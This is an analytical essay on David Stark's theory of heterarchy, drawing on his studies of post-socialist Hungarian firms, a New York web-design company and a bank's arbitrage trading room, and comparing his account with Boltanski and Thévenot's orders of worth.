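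Stark explains this as a hedge, like the toolmakers' afternoons. A manager in 1993 could not know whether his firm's survival would depend on profit. It might survive just as well because it employed too many people to close, or because other firms depended on its supplies. In Knight's terms, he faced uncertainty, not risk. According to Stark, the manager asked not only whether he would pass the market's test, but also under what conditions passing it was "neither sufficient nor necessary to survive". So he arranged his assets in forms that he could justify by more than one standard.

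In *Papers*, an annotated list of his articles, Stark compares the process to a game his children made up after leaving their Monopoly houses and hotels at a friend's. They built on the board with Lego instead, and the rules gradually shifted from bankrupting opponents to attracting customers. Stark says East European capitalism was built "with the ruins of communism", not on them.

The ownership data are good evidence that mixed forms existed in the largest firms, and the fieldwork makes the motive plausible. Stark claims that organisational diversity *can* form a basis for greater adaptability, but a survey of shareholders taken in the middle of an upheaval cannot test that claim or show whether mixed firms did better. Nor can it rule out that the mixture was a stage on the way to ordinary private ownership. Stark acknowledged that the improvisation might end in private property and competitive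 markets, though he thought it more likely that the boundaries would stay blurred. The question was still debated in 2001, when Stark and Bruszt defended the idea of several routes out of socialism against the sociologist Michael Burawoy in *One Way or Multiple Paths*.

### Who was left with the debts

Stark saw from the start that the hedge had a drawback. While firms were scattering their assets among new companies, the state was consolidating the debts of firms and banks, turning private debts into public liabilities. The state had looked after firms under socialism by trying to manage their assets centrally, and in the first years afterwards it did so by taking charge of the debts they could not pay.

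In the invented metalworks, the new company would hold the good machines and the parent would keep the old loans. If a bank asks for its money, the managers can say that the workshop is a separate private business. If a ministry official asks why they hold shares in it, they can cite the need for private initiative, and if he threatens to cut off support, they can reply that the property is largely public and that 2,000 people work there. Each answer is true and appeals to a standard that the questioner would find hard to reject. Stark warns that people who can justify themselves by many principles may in practice be accountable to none. The same problem arises when software makes part of the decision.

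Multiple standards are probably not the only cause of the evasion. A government that cared only about employment could have taken over the same debts, and firms with one owner and one measure of success have also passed their losses to taxpayers. But the mixture of standards made the evasion easier to defend, because each questioner had authority over only part of the explanation.

The toolmakers at the rubber factory also switched standards whenever it helped them, but they did it in front of one another. If a man claimed extra for skill on Monday and extra for hours on Thursday, the lathe operator would object. The metalworks' managers could give the bank and the ministry different accounts with little risk that the two would compare them. Németh lists accountability among the problems heterarchies face, and the Hungarian cases suggest that the number of standards matters less than whether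 the people who hold them can hear the answers given to one another.

By 1996 Stark was applying McCulloch's term to these firms in a report titled *Heterarchy*, whose subtitle mentions "asset ambiguity" and the post-socialist firm. His next two cases were New York companies, whose employees had no state wage to fall back on.

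## A web-design firm and a trading room in New York around 2000

In the spring of 1999, Stark and his Columbia University colleague Monique Girard began visiting a web-design company in Manhattan's Flatiron District. They observed it for two years and gave it the pseudonym NetKnowHow. So many young internet firms had opened nearby that people called the area Silicon Alley. By 1999 these "new media" businesses employed almost 100,000 people in Manhattan, more than the city's traditional publishing and advertising industries combined, according to *Distributing intelligence and organizing diversity in new media projects* (Girard and Stark, 2002).

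Nobody in the industry knew how to measure whether a website was good. Companies that wanted to sell shares had to list their risks for the American financial regulator, and one wrote that no standards existed for measuring whether internet advertising worked. Another warned, "we may never be profitable". Web-design firms kept revising their idea of what they sold. Many began by designing pages and then decided that clients were paying for advice. Later they learned to connect a site to the client's billing and warehouse computers, and some accepted shares in internet start-ups in place of part of their fee. Rivals could copy a good idea quickly because almost nothing was patentable. Firms could not assign probabilities to which kind of site would make money, a condition the economist Frank Knight called uncertainty.

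### What each trade counted as good

A typical project at NetKnowHow lasted 60 to 90 days and brought in between several hundred thousand and nearly a million dollars. The project team included people from five occupations, each of whom also belonged to a permanent group of colleagues in the same occupation. Girard and Stark describe the standards of four of these occupations.

| Occupation | A good site | Accepted proof |
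|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Is logical, fast and accurate | Tests of speed, efficiency, security and reliability |
| Designers | Excites visitors and conveys the client's brand | New clients, large audiences, prizes |
| Information architects, who plan how visitors find their way around | Is clear and easy to use | Statistics on visitors' behaviour, such as the share who go on to buy |
| Merchandising specialists | Sells goods by suggestion and surprise | Sales of each product compared with the stock |

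The fifth group, the business strategists, advised clients on what a website should do for their business. Stark later named them among those who disagreed about value, but he and Girard gave them no separate test. Girard and Stark argue that profit, perhaps the obvious test, could not settle which standard the team should follow, because NetKnowHow could stay profitable only by anticipating what people would next expect of a good site. That is a fair argument for a firm whose market changed every few months, though it gives the firm only a commercial reason to tolerate the other standards.

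Suppose the team is planning the home page of a department store. The information architect wants a large search box because her figures show that visitors who search tend to buy. The merchandiser wants visitors to see the new coats before they find the socks they came for. The designer thinks the box spoils the page, and the programmer warns that each search of the store's old database will take eight seconds. Each of them could produce evidence, but they have no agreed way to weigh an eight-second delay against a spoiled page.

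The staff did agree that a good colleague was skilled, worked well with others and learned quickly, and they didn't care about diplomas. When the firm introduced formal evaluations in 2000, each employee chose five co-workers to write them. This shared respect probably made the quarrels easier to bear. People told the researchers "We yell and scream", usually while describing what Girard and Stark call a friendly rivalry.

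### The dispute over "the user"

One quarrel lasted many months. The information architects believed their statistics gave them a special claim to represent "the user", the site's future visitor, and they hoped everyone would come to judge a site by how well it worked for users. This seemed to work at first, because people across the company began to talk about the user.

The other trades then developed their own versions of the user. The merchandisers ran seminars in which they described the user as a shopper and cited different research in support. The programmers more quietly developed a version too. A designer called the architects' studies "arbitrary", and the architects called him "irrational" in return. The firm's leading designer defended him with a better argument, that the researchers had collected their data at one stage of the web's development and new kinds of site could make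 the findings obsolete.

His objection applies to many metrics. The architects could have measured visitors' behaviour perfectly and still have been wrong about next year, because the sites where they measured it were about to disappear. This is why Girard and Stark consider such disputes vital. A firm that had adopted one profession's test as its official one would have improved its sites by that test while the market moved elsewhere. The dispute was still unresolved when the fieldwork ended, so they could not observe whether it had helped NetKnowHow foresee anything its competitors missed.

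### How a site got finished

Projects officially passed from planning to design to production, but deadlines were so tight that programmers started looking through their old code for usable pieces as soon as they heard the first ideas. The information architect consulted the programmers while she drew the site's blueprint, called a wire frame, because even a perfect plan was useless if they could not build it in time. Clients saw new features on competitors' sites and asked for them too. Even a change in the order of the checkout steps could force the programmers to restructure a database. Aaron, a 27-year-old project lead, compared the work to a jigsaw puzzle whose picture on the box keeps changing while someone tips extra pieces into your lap.

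Each trade therefore had to explain its choices to the others. Sometimes one persuaded another, but Girard and Stark found that they more often reached a settlement, which suspended the argument without resolving it. A team might ask the project lead for a compromise, perhaps keeping the search box but making it smaller. Or both sides might leave the choice to the client, so that each could accept the result without giving up its principle. Deadlines also settled many disputes. Thirty people worked in one open room, so colleagues could hear an argument and would tell the pair to settle it and get back to work.

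A finished website was a provisional settlement among several ideas of a good website. Girard and Stark regard the freedom to reopen the argument on the next project as the main advantage of settling without agreeing. The firm delivered on time without giving up any of its standards. However, the staff relied on a project lead or a paying client to end disputes they could not resolve themselves, so NetKnowHow was less clearly a heterarchy when somebody had to decide than it was during the arguments.

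### Long hours and layoffs

The arrangement was tiring. Every autumn, employees worked day and night to open online shops before the holiday season, and futons and mattresses covered the office floor. Some wore headphones to block out noise and discourage interruptions. Everyone would have preferred to work on one project at a time, but the firm had little capital and charged clients by the hour, so it often assigned people to several.

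A young programmer summed up the system by saying, "I'm accountable to everybody who counts on me." Girard and Stark quote this as a neat description of teamwork, but it also describes a workload with no obvious limit. An employee with one boss can ask which of two urgent tasks matters more, whereas here colleagues in four other trades might each have a good claim on the programmer's afternoon. Managers in other decentralised companies told researchers that they could no longer tell who their boss was. Girard and Stark give no figures for resignations or illness, so their account doesn't show how much the firm's flexibility strained its staff.

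NetKnowHow had about 15 employees when the study began and more than 100 eighteen months later. Internet share prices began to fall in April 2000, and work became scarce across the industry. The firm stopped taking internet start-ups as clients, turned to retailers that also had physical shops, and experimented with applications for wireless devices. It still had three rounds of layoffs and shrank to about 40 people. Girard and Stark call its survival an accomplishment, because much larger and richer competitors had collapsed.

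The change of clients is the kind of adaptation their argument predicts. But NetKnowHow had also been profitable before the crash and had never taken venture capital, and a cautious firm with one standard of value might have survived for those reasons alone. More than half of the people who had helped keep NetKnowHow adaptable still lost their jobs.

### Arbitrage and the price of a merger

The other New York site was far richer. In *Tools of the trade*, Beunza and Stark (2004) describe the equity trading room of a large international bank in Lower Manhattan, which they call International Securities. Stark and the sociologist Daniel Beunza made sixty half-day visits over more than two years. They sat between traders at three of the room's ten desks, followed trades as they unfolded and interviewed the staff. In the final year the bank gave them a place at a desk, with a computer and a telephone.

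The room's business was arbitrage, which means profiting from a difference between prices that ought to match. In the textbook case, the price of gold in London exceeds the price in New York by more than the cost of shipping, so a trader buys in New York and sells in London. Modern arbitrage compares things that are related but not identical. A traditional investor studies a company to work out what it is worth, whereas an arbitrage trader prices one security, such as a share or a bond, by comparing it with another, and tries to cancel out everything else that could affect the result.

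In an invented example, company A is buying company T and will give 0.8 of its own shares for each T share. A's shares trade at $50, so a T share will be worth $40 if the merger happens. It trades at only $36 because the merger might fail. A merger trader can take these steps:

1. She buys 100 T shares for $3,600.
2. She borrows 80 A shares and sells them for $4,000, which leaves her $400 ahead.
3. If the merger goes through, her 100 T shares become 80 A shares. She returns these to the lender and keeps the $400, whatever A's price has done in the meantime.
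4. If the merger fails and T falls to $20 while A stays at $50, she sells her T shares for $2,000 and pays $4,000 to buy back the 80 A shares. After counting the $400, she has lost $1,600.

Before fees and interest, she breaks even on average if the merger has an 80 per cent chance of going through, since 0.8 × $400 equals 0.2 × $1,600. The trade is a bet on the merger, worth making only if she thinks the chance is higher than that.

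The desk's usual formula, as Beunza and Stark give it, sets T's price equal to A's price times the exchange ratio times the probability of the merger. With these prices, the implied probability is 36 ÷ 40, or 90 per cent, because the formula treats T as worthless if the merger fails. Two sensible people can therefore infer different probabilities from the same prices if they assume different values for T after a failed merger. Traders also used implied probabilities to guess what rival banks believed, a practice that Stark later found could amplify errors as well as correct them.

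### One share, four models

Each desk specialised in one kind of comparison and had the formulas and screens for it. Beunza and Stark use the aircraft maker Boeing to show that one company has many properties a trader might isolate. The last column of the table shows how their account of the desks applies to a Boeing share.

| Desk | Principle of valuation | What a Boeing share is to this desk |
|---|---|---|
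| Merger | A target's price approaches what the buyer has offered | A share in a possible buyer or target |
| Index | A contract on a share index moves into line with the shares in it | One small part of a basket |
| Convertible bond | A bond that its owner can exchange for shares is worth a bond plus an option | Something a lender might receive instead of repayment |
| Statistical | Prices that stray from their recent average tend to return to it | A number that is unusually high or low |

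The index desk traded futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date. Someone who buys the shares today collects dividends but gives up the interest the money could have earned, so the fair price of the contract is today's index plus interest minus dividends. The formula is *F* = *S*e^((*r* − *q*)*T*), where *S* is the index, *r* the interest rate, *q* the dividend rate and *T* the time in years. With an index of 1,200, interest of 5 per cent, dividends of 1 per cent and three months to run, *F* is about 1,212. If the contract trades at 1,215, the desk sells it and buys the shares. Such gaps are tiny and soon close, so this desk cared a great deal about fast data.

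The convertible bond desk looked at shares as a lender would. It wanted to know how likely the company was to default and how much its share price moved, because larger moves make the right to exchange a bond for shares more valuable. If a bond would be worth $950 without that right and sells for $1,000, the buyer is paying $50 for the right. If the desk's model values the right at $70, the bond is cheap.

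Statistical arbitrage relied on computer programs that the traders called robots. Tom, who ran one, compared it to a coin that came up heads 55 per cent of the time, and said the point was to flip it a lot. Betting a dollar each time, he would gain an average of ten cents per flip. He could easily be behind after a hundred flips, but after ten thousand he would almost certainly be ahead, unless something made all the flips go wrong together.

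These desks could take opposite positions in Boeing on the same morning without any of them making a mistake, because each priced a different property of the stock. The traders teased one another about their different approaches. One on the desk that handled customers' orders said that statistical arbitrage was like playing video games. A statistical trader believed that looking at the data himself, instead of letting his robot trade, only made him more biased.

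In the Hungarian factory, toolmakers had argued about rules for dividing money, and at NetKnowHow people had cited metrics to support their views. The trading room is Stark's first case in which people had built the competing principles into analytic models that also triggered action. A junior trader on the customer desk programmed a spreadsheet cell to turn cyan when a client's conditions were met and dark green when they were not, so he no longer had to check the conditions for each trade. A robot bought and sold by itself. A program that bet on prices returning to their average ignored the company's earnings, and one designed around earnings ignored the average. Beunza and Stark compare these tools to night-vision goggles that are also blinders. A trader needed a model, but the model contained his own beliefs, so looking harder at his screen would not show him where those beliefs were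 wrong.

### Seats, shouts and robots

The room's manager, whom Beunza and Stark call Bob, relied on people to supply the information missing from the traders' screens. His 160 staff shared one open floor. He forbade traders to stack their monitors, so that they could see across the room, and gave programmers and operations staff desks as large as the traders' when other banks were sending them to back offices. He had a corner office but usually sat at an ordinary desk in the middle of the floor. He moved everyone about every six months, a few people at a time, because he had noticed that people who had once sat together kept helping each other, even if they did not get on. One trader remembered that at a previous bank there were areas of the floor where he had never spoken to anyone.

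Much of the help concerned things missing from a neighbour's model. The merger trader in the example above assumes she can borrow 80 A shares. If A is a small company whose shares seldom change hands, she may not be able to, and her hedge fails. The stock loan desk, which lent and borrowed shares all day, could warn her. The index desk knew whether it was expensive to swap one class of a company's shares for another. The convertible bond desk knew about bonds that a merger would turn into shares, for which no single screen showed all the prices. Sometimes the merger traders' only warning was a curse they overheard from the stock loan desk. Max, a senior merger trader, also valued hearing nothing of interest, since it meant there was probably nothing serious to worry about.

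Neighbouring desks could also supply the idea for a trade. On 25 January 2001 the Canadian company Investors Group announced that it would buy MacKenzie Financial, and offered MacKenzie's shareholders a choice between cash and Investors Group shares. The cash was the better offer. A desk for unusual deals, which sat between the stock loan and merger desks, reasoned that MacKenzie's directors would not take the cash, because selling would look bad. The desk planned to borrow shares from holders like these, collect the cash for them, use part of it to buy the shares it had to return, and keep the rest as profit.

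The plan depended on most shareholders asking for cash. Investors Group had a limited amount to pay out, so if most asked for it, the company would ration the cash and make up the rest in shares, which the traders could return to the lenders. If few did, the traders would receive only cash and have to buy shares at a ruinous price. They went through the twenty largest shareholders and judged that the biggest, the fund manager Fidelity with 13 per cent, would take cash because it had a duty to its investors. They were unsure about the hedge funds. The head of the desk shouted the question across to the merger traders, who were working on the same deal. "Cash! We're taking cash", they answered. He concluded that hedge funds elsewhere would do the same, and he was right.

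The trade is a clear example of how two desks' methods could produce a third method, but a less convincing example of correction. The merger traders reported what they themselves would do, and the desk treated one bank's answer as evidence about the whole market. If the other funds had reasoned differently, the same shout would have made the traders confident in a losing bet.

In the trading room, Tom used a robot, a program that would go on trading as though prices had stopped moving if price data stopped arriving. He therefore had a moving mark on one screen that froze when the feed stopped, and five coloured squares that showed how fast his orders were getting through. But these indicators might also be wrong, and so might any he added to check them. So Tom listened to the merger traders beside him. Screams of agony suggested that it was a bad time to trade, and if he heard more of them,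 "maybe I should not use the system even if it's green". Those traders were using other models, so their screams could warn him of problems his own instruments had missed.

He also told the researchers about a morning when delayed data hurt another bank. Share prices were rising fast, but a fault at Reuters, which supplied the figures, delayed them at some banks, while futures prices arrived on time. Shares therefore looked cheap on the affected screens, and traders bought heavily. International Securities had current figures and sold to them, making $2 million in an hour. The story shows how badly a sound model can do with stale data. International Securities profited because it had better data, so the story does not show the value of sitting together.

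Bob, the manager, also used his seating plan to preserve useful disagreement by keeping some traders apart. The bank had four statistical robots, and he put their traders in different parts of the room and did not encourage them to talk to each other. If the robots had grown alike, they would have lost money on the same days. Each trader sat near desks of other kinds, whose traders could warn him, and away from the people most likely to copy him.

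The attack on the World Trade Center in September 2001 damaged the trading room. The traders resumed work on 17 September in makeshift quarters in New Jersey, and Beunza joined them there in the first week. In *The Organization of Responsiveness* (2003), Beunza and Stark argue that contingency plans can fall short because nobody can list in advance what will be useful in a disaster, and that people used to working across desks and standards can improvise when this happens. The Social Science Research Council's *Trading Sites* adds that the traders in the temporary room highly valued physical closeness.

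### Rival standards or rival estimates

An early version of the trading-room study, Beunza and Stark's *How to Recognize Opportunities*, had "heterarchical search" in its subtitle, but the room was only partly heterarchical. Each desk had its own principle of valuation and had to take account of its neighbours', but all of them existed to make money, and profits from the merger desk could be compared directly with profits from automated trading. A desk that lost money year after year probably could not have defended itself by pointing to its method. The desks had competing ways of finding a profitable price, whereas NetKnowHow's designers and programmers disagreed about what they should be producing.

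For other organisations, the trading room is good evidence for using several models and comparing them, but weaker evidence about how to handle conflicting values. When two models estimate the same thing, comparing them can expose an error, and later events may show which was right. A trader, for example, can eventually check a merger model against the merger. But when one metric measures a website's usability and another measures how exciting it is, no later event will prove that the site should have been more usable and less exciting.

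### What a single successful site can show

Both studies are ethnographies, in which researchers spend a long time among people at work, watching and asking questions. The method suits questions about how something happens. A researcher writing a questionnaire would not have thought to ask Tom about screaming, and an organisation chart would not have shown that NetKnowHow's trades each had their own "user". Stark told Harrington that a good ethnographer does not start out knowing what to look for. A single case can also refute a general claim. People at NetKnowHow delivered websites for two years without agreeing on what made a website good, which shows that a team can function without that agreement.

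One successful case cannot show that the disagreement caused the success. International Securities earned considerably more than the industry average, and Beunza and Stark attribute this to the way its traders interpreted information together. But the bank also had clever traders, expensive technology and a thoughtful manager, which may have contributed. Bob contrasted his room with a vast one in Connecticut where, he said, communication was chaos, but that was his opinion of a competitor, and Beunza and Stark did not study that room.

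If six of ten trading rooms that mixed their desks made good profits, and so did six of ten that kept them apart, mixing would have made no difference to profits. A researcher who spent two years in one of the successful mixed rooms would accurately record neighbours correcting each other every day and the room prospering. To discover that mixing made no difference, she would also have to visit rooms that kept their desks apart, and some that had failed.

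Choosing which moments to record raises a similar difficulty. Traders remember the overheard curse that saved them, but perhaps not the one that made them abandon a good trade. Tom may have switched off a profitable robot many times because a colleague was shouting about something else. A log of each time he overrode the robot, and what it would have earned otherwise, would have helped settle the question.

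Stark distinguishes productive friction, which concerns principles, from destructive friction, which is personal and often petty. The distinction is useful only if an observer can tell the two apart before the outcome is known. When a NetKnowHow designer called the architects' studies arbitrary and they called him irrational, the remarks were both principled and personal. If the firm had gone bankrupt that month, the exchange might have served as an example of destructive friction.

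In *Coordination through dissonance*, part of a symposium on Stark's book, Beckert (2011) praised the field studies but warned that Stark may overemphasise dissonance and take too much order for granted. The New York cases support this warning. Deadlines and clients ended NetKnowHow's arguments, and the trading room had Bob's seating plan and a daily count of profit. Another firm could copy the arguments without having any of these sources of order. In the same symposium, the economist David Dequech objected to explaining innovation only by dissonance inside organisations, since innovation can have other sources.

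To look for evidence beyond single sites, Stark later worked with Mathijs de Vaan and Balázs Vedres to collect records of about 12,500 video games, every one released commercially between 1979 and 2009, and of the careers of some 140,000 people who made them. Stark reports that teams were most likely to produce a game that was both distinctive and highly praised when they combined groups with very different experience and had some members who belonged to more than one group. The records include failures as well as hits, which allows a comparison that was not possible with two New York firms. But a difference in developers' past games is only a rough substitute for a disagreement about what makes a game good, and career records don't show what the developers said to one another.

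## Stark's theory of heterarchy, 2009, and how it differs from orders of worth

Stark extended his case for friction from the Hungarian factory and the two New York firms to any organisation that faces uncertainty. He wrote in his 2017 essay that "organizations create wealth when they support dissonant principles of worth", and his reasoning begins with how people search.

### Looking for something nobody can describe

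Stark and colleagues open their book with searches in which people can't say what they want but recognise it when they find it. Looking up a colleague's email address is different, because the person knows in advance what a successful search will produce. John Dewey, the American pragmatist philosopher, called the first kind of search inquiry. He thought a ready-made problem was only "an assigned task". In practice, people start in a confusing situation and learn exactly what the problem was while they are finding a way out of it.

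Richard Lester and Michael Piore, whose research on product development Stark uses, found that some new products came from combining different fields. Faded designer jeans combined workmen's clothing with laundry techniques from hospitals and hotels, and the mobile phone combined the radio with the telephone. No manager could have started by dividing such a project among specialists, because nobody could yet say what the product was.

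People still need some standard for recognising a discovery. Gas was a waste product of turning coal into coke until somebody saw that it could light factories. A coke maker who judged everything by his output of coke had little reason to investigate it. *L'hétérarchie, ou de la dissonance organisée* (Dumez, 2012), a review of Stark's book, describes two ways inquiry can fail. People find nothing if they have no idea what they are looking for, and nothing new if they know exactly what they are looking for.

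Stark reasons that if confusing situations prompt inquiry, an organisation can create its own instead of waiting for them to come from outside. It can do so by letting people disagree, on principle, about what is valuable.

### Two features of a heterarchy

Stark's book, as quoted by Dumez, defines heterarchy as a form of "distributed intelligence" whose units are "laterally accountable according to diverse principles of evaluation". The definition combines lateral accountability with diverse principles of evaluation, though an organisation could have either without the other.

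Distributed intelligence means that almost every unit takes part in the search for new things. Stark (2010), in *El sentido de la disonancia*, a Spanish version of the book's first chapter, explains why it is needed using a landscape image from the biologist Stuart Kauffman. Each point on the landscape is a possible way of running a firm, and its height represents how well that way works. If the land rises smoothly to one peak, planners at headquarters can reach the top by always walking uphill. On rugged land, the same rule may leave them on a small hill surrounded by mountains, so it helps to have many people exploring in different directions.

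Stark's example of a rugged landscape is the car industry. General Motors' business was once clearly making cars out of steel, rubber and plastic. By the time Stark wrote, computer components made up the largest share of a car's value, finance brought in the largest share of the profits, and pensions and health insurance were among the highest costs. Carmakers had also begun to design all the parts of a car at once, with each team adjusting to the others' changes. Headquarters can't follow so many adjustments, so the teams check one another and authority runs between them.

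A firm could do all this under a single standard. The second feature, organised dissonance, means that unranked standards compete, so each unit has to account for itself by several of them.

Stark also redefines entrepreneurship as the ability to keep several principles in play and exploit the friction between them. He attributes this ability to organisations rather than individuals. The sociologist Ronald Burt had described brokers who profit by carrying information between groups that have no contact. Stark thinks people have to produce the most innovative ideas rather than collect them, and that this takes close familiarity with both groups. He therefore expects innovation where groups overlap.

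### Why several standards keep options open

Sociologists who study populations of organisations had argued that a varied population is more likely to include an organisation that suits changed conditions. Stark applied this argument inside the firm.

Stark told Harrington that organisations in fast-changing surroundings risk "getting trapped in your own successes". Suppose the online shop judges its recommendation tool by revenue alone for five years. It hires analysts who are good at raising revenue and dismisses the engineer who could make decent recommendations from very little personal data. Then a new law restricts the use of personal data, and the shop has to rebuild the tool. If the legal team had been able to contest each version, the shop would probably still employ the engineer.

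Keeping the engineer costs money in the meantime. If following revenue alone earns the shop an extra £1 million every year but loses it £8 million in any year when the rules change, the hedge pays on average when the yearly chance of a change is above one in eight. Stark is writing about situations where nobody can estimate that chance, so this calculation can't show that he is right. But a manager who drops the hedge is betting that the chance is lower, whether or not she has thought about it.

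### From a disagreement to a new combination

Stark takes from the economist Joseph Schumpeter the idea that innovation recombines existing things, and he describes in general terms how friction leads to recombination. An invented quarrel illustrates the steps. Customers of the online shop return a third of the shoes they order.

1. **Two standards meet over one thing.** The finance team counts every returned pair as a loss and wants to charge for returns. The service team thinks free returns are a matter of fairness, since nobody can try on a shoe through a screen.
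2. **Neither side can win with its own proof.** The cost of a return doesn't answer the point about fairness, and letters from grateful customers don't answer the point about cost.
3. **People notice what they had taken for granted.** Both teams had treated a return as the end of a sale. To strengthen their case, the service staff read the notes that customers enclose, and most of them say that the shoe was too small.
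4. **Somebody describes a resource in a new way.** The notes had been rubbish to one team and complaints to the other. They are also a record of how each brand's sizes run.
5. **The shop combines old things into something new.** It uses the notes to advise customers on size before they order, and fewer shoes come back.
6. **The teams settle for the time being.** Returns stay free for a year, and the teams still disagree about whether they ought to be.

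A clever clerk might have thought of the size guide without any quarrel, but Stark claims that friction makes new combinations more frequent, much as a higher mutation rate produces more variation in genetics. He adds that when several principles are in play, nobody can mistake one of them for the natural order of things. He does not pursue another implication of the comparison. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so an organisation that produces more new combinations also needs a good way of rejecting bad ones.

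Stark requires the rivals to keep to principles, give reasons and know when to stop arguing. Otherwise argument replaces action, so people need a shared sense of when to make a temporary settlement.

Members of a mixed team must also tolerate ambiguity for a while. From the study of video-game teams, Stark identified two ways such a team can fail. Its members may dismiss one another as soon as they don't understand each other, or they may agree too quickly on the little they have in common. He found that people who belonged to two of a team's groups helped prevent both failures by creating enough trust for the others to be patient.

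### Coordination through misunderstanding

Most sociologists explain cooperation by something people share, such as values or expectations. Stark concludes that people sometimes coordinate "not despite but because of misunderstandings". He uses "misunderstanding" to mean that people attach different meanings to the same person, object or idea, and that each meaning may be reasonable.

NetKnowHow's arguments about "the user" fit this description. Each trade meant something different by the word, and sharing it allowed them all to work on one site. If they had needed to agree first on who the user was, they might never have started, or might have settled for a definition too vague to be useful.

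Misunderstanding can help while people are still deciding what to make, but it is much less likely to help once they have to carry out an exact instruction. Two nurses who understand "one dose" differently are a danger to the patient, even if both meanings are reasonable. Stark himself asks what the limits of dissonance are.

### The rebuke of 1986 and the break with *On Justification*

Stark presented his factory paper at the Paris seminar in December 1986, with parts of the text still blank. As he remembers it, Thévenot immediately told the doctoral students that Stark had not understood the theory, that his eclectic use of it was misleading, and that they should not copy him. "The first user, it seems, was also the first abuser", Stark wrote thirty years later. He admits that he did not follow the theory faithfully, but says this was because his fieldwork had led him to a different view.

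The main difference is that Boltanski and Thévenot treat doubt about which order of worth applies as an obstacle to overcome, while Stark treats it as an opportunity to exploit. For Boltanski and Thévenot, people can act together once they know which order applies, as the two drivers can once both accept the highway code. Stark objects that an order can't remove doubt about which order applies. A team planning a department store's home page, for example, has no code to tell it whether to judge the page by its beauty or its sales. Both views may be right, but for different tasks, since the drivers want to go home and the team wants a page that competitors haven't thought of.

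The two theories also differ over what counts as a principle. Boltanski and Thévenot admit only standards that satisfy their six conditions, while Stark identifies the principles afresh in each case. The NetKnowHow programmers' idea of good code, as logical, fast and accurate, satisfies several of the six conditions, because code can be better or worse, tests can rank it, anyone can in theory learn to write it well, and learning takes years of effort.

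In *Traduttore, traditore?*, a review of more than 100 articles that use the theory, Grattarola, Gond and Haefliger (2023) explain that an order of worth ranks the members of a society, that people throughout a broad culture can appeal to it, and that its inequalities must benefit society. Most people never write code, so a standard of good code can't rank them. A programmer asked why anyone else should care about good code would probably say that it runs reliably and doesn't waste people's time, which is a sound answer but belongs to the industrial order. By Boltanski and Thévenot's conditions, good code is therefore a local measure of industrial worth, not an order in itself.

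The information architects' statistics on visitors are industrial proofs too, so Boltanski and Thévenot would see much of the quarrel between programmers and architects as a dispute within one order about which test to use. Stark counts two principles, which lets him study friction that an analysis based on the six orders would miss. But his looser definition gives him no firm rule for what is *not* a principle. A sales team could present its attachment to its bonus as a belief in serving demand. Stark requires rivals to give reasons, which excludes the crudest cases, but unlike the six conditions, this requirement doesn't test whether people outside the team gain anything.

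The two theories also treat disputes differently. Grattarola and colleagues explain that, in Boltanski and Thévenot's account, people in a stable organisation follow its conventions and start to justify themselves only when these are missing or in doubt. For Stark, people in a good organisation justify themselves as part of their ordinary work. His New York cases also tie each standard to an occupation or a trading desk. This is closer to older sociology, in which every group has its own values, than to Boltanski and Thévenot's engineer, who changes standards as he moves through his day. Stark's Hungarian toolmakers, who switched standards whenever it suited them, are more like the engineer.

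A dispute may end with one order prevailing, but people may also compromise, strike a private deal or drop the matter. Dumez therefore oversimplifies in writing that, for Boltanski and Thévenot, one order always prevails eventually because unresolved conflict is unstable. Compromise comes closest to Stark's temporary settlement, but ambiguity plays a different role in each. The imaginary hospital's reserved appointments last as long as nobody asks which principle they serve, whereas a settlement at NetKnowHow interrupted an argument that everyone knew about and expected to resume on the next project.

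The theories still have much in common. Both reject the division between economic value and moral values, and both hold that each standard has its own proofs and its own objects, with no common scale between them. In both theories, people calculate within a standard, so calculation can't decide between standards. Stark illustrates the six orders with an academic letter of recommendation, which might praise a candidate as creative, productive, a good citizen, widely cited, loyal to her students and successful at winning grants, with one phrase for each order.

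### Where the stability comes from

The sociologist Jens Beckert, who had warned that Stark takes too much order for granted, shares Stark's dissatisfaction with theories in which people simply follow existing models. Beckert observes that if they did, it would be hard to see why uncertainty was a problem or how the economy could change. But firms and markets need things that people take for granted, and he asks how one theory can include both dissonance and stability.

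Stark has partial answers. He told Harrington that an organisation can't hold together without some shared sense of purpose. He also cites the United States Constitution as a stable heterarchy, in which three branches of government each have their own source of legitimacy and none is supreme. The example supports Beckert as much as Stark, because the branches accept one written text and a set of procedures for ending disputes, such as the vote by which Congress can override a president's veto. If their rivalry is stable because they agree on procedure, something ranks above the competing principles, and Stark's theory needs to account for it.

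David Dequech argued that innovation has sources other than dissonance, though he accepted that dissonance may produce it better than they do. He also objected to *defining* entrepreneurship by dissonance. If entrepreneurs are by definition people who use several principles at once, no firm with a single standard can be entrepreneurial, and no evidence could show otherwise. Lester and Piore's examples don't solve this problem, because radio and telephone engineers could contribute different knowledge without disagreeing about what a good product is.

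Dumez also objects that Stark always values heterarchy positively, although his own theory implies that an organisation should keep alive the view that heterarchy is a bad idea. Dumez thinks the practical question is how to combine heterarchy with hierarchy. Stark answers cautiously that reporting rules probably push large organisations towards hierarchy, but that they can protect islands of heterarchy within them, and should do so if their surroundings are turbulent.

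### Jensen's single objective

The American economist Michael Jensen argued that a firm told to maximise several things at once has no objective, and that nobody can hold its managers to account. For example, suppose a shop manager decides how much to spend on customer service each week. If the manager spends *x* thousand pounds, profit is 12*x* − *x*² thousand pounds and satisfaction is 20*x* − *x*² points out of 100.

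| Weekly spending on service | Profit | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| £4,000 | £32,000 | 64 |
| £6,000 | £36,000 | 84 |
| £8,000 | £32,000 | 96 |
| £10,000 | £20,000 | 100 |
| £12,000 | £0 | 96 |

An instruction to maximise both profit and customer satisfaction rules out spending £4,000, because £6,000 is better on both counts, and it rules out £12,000 in the same way. But between £6,000 and £10,000, every gain in satisfaction reduces profit, and the instruction gives no guidance. A manager who spends £10,000 can say that she put customers first, and the owner can't tell whether she used good judgement or wanted a large department and a quiet life. Jensen's remedy was for managers to maximise the firm's long-run market value and treat everything else as a means to it.

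In his 2017 essay, Stark replies to an imaginary critic who says that a company must look to the bottom line, though he does not name Jensen. Companies that look at nothing else "do so at their peril", he writes, because they also need inspired and well-treated employees, an excellent product, civic virtue and public attention. He points out that these, together with profit, cover all six of Boltanski and Thévenot's orders. This is a weak reply to Jensen, because Stark recommends the other principles as a course to "long-term viability", and Jensen could accept every one of them as a means to long-run value.

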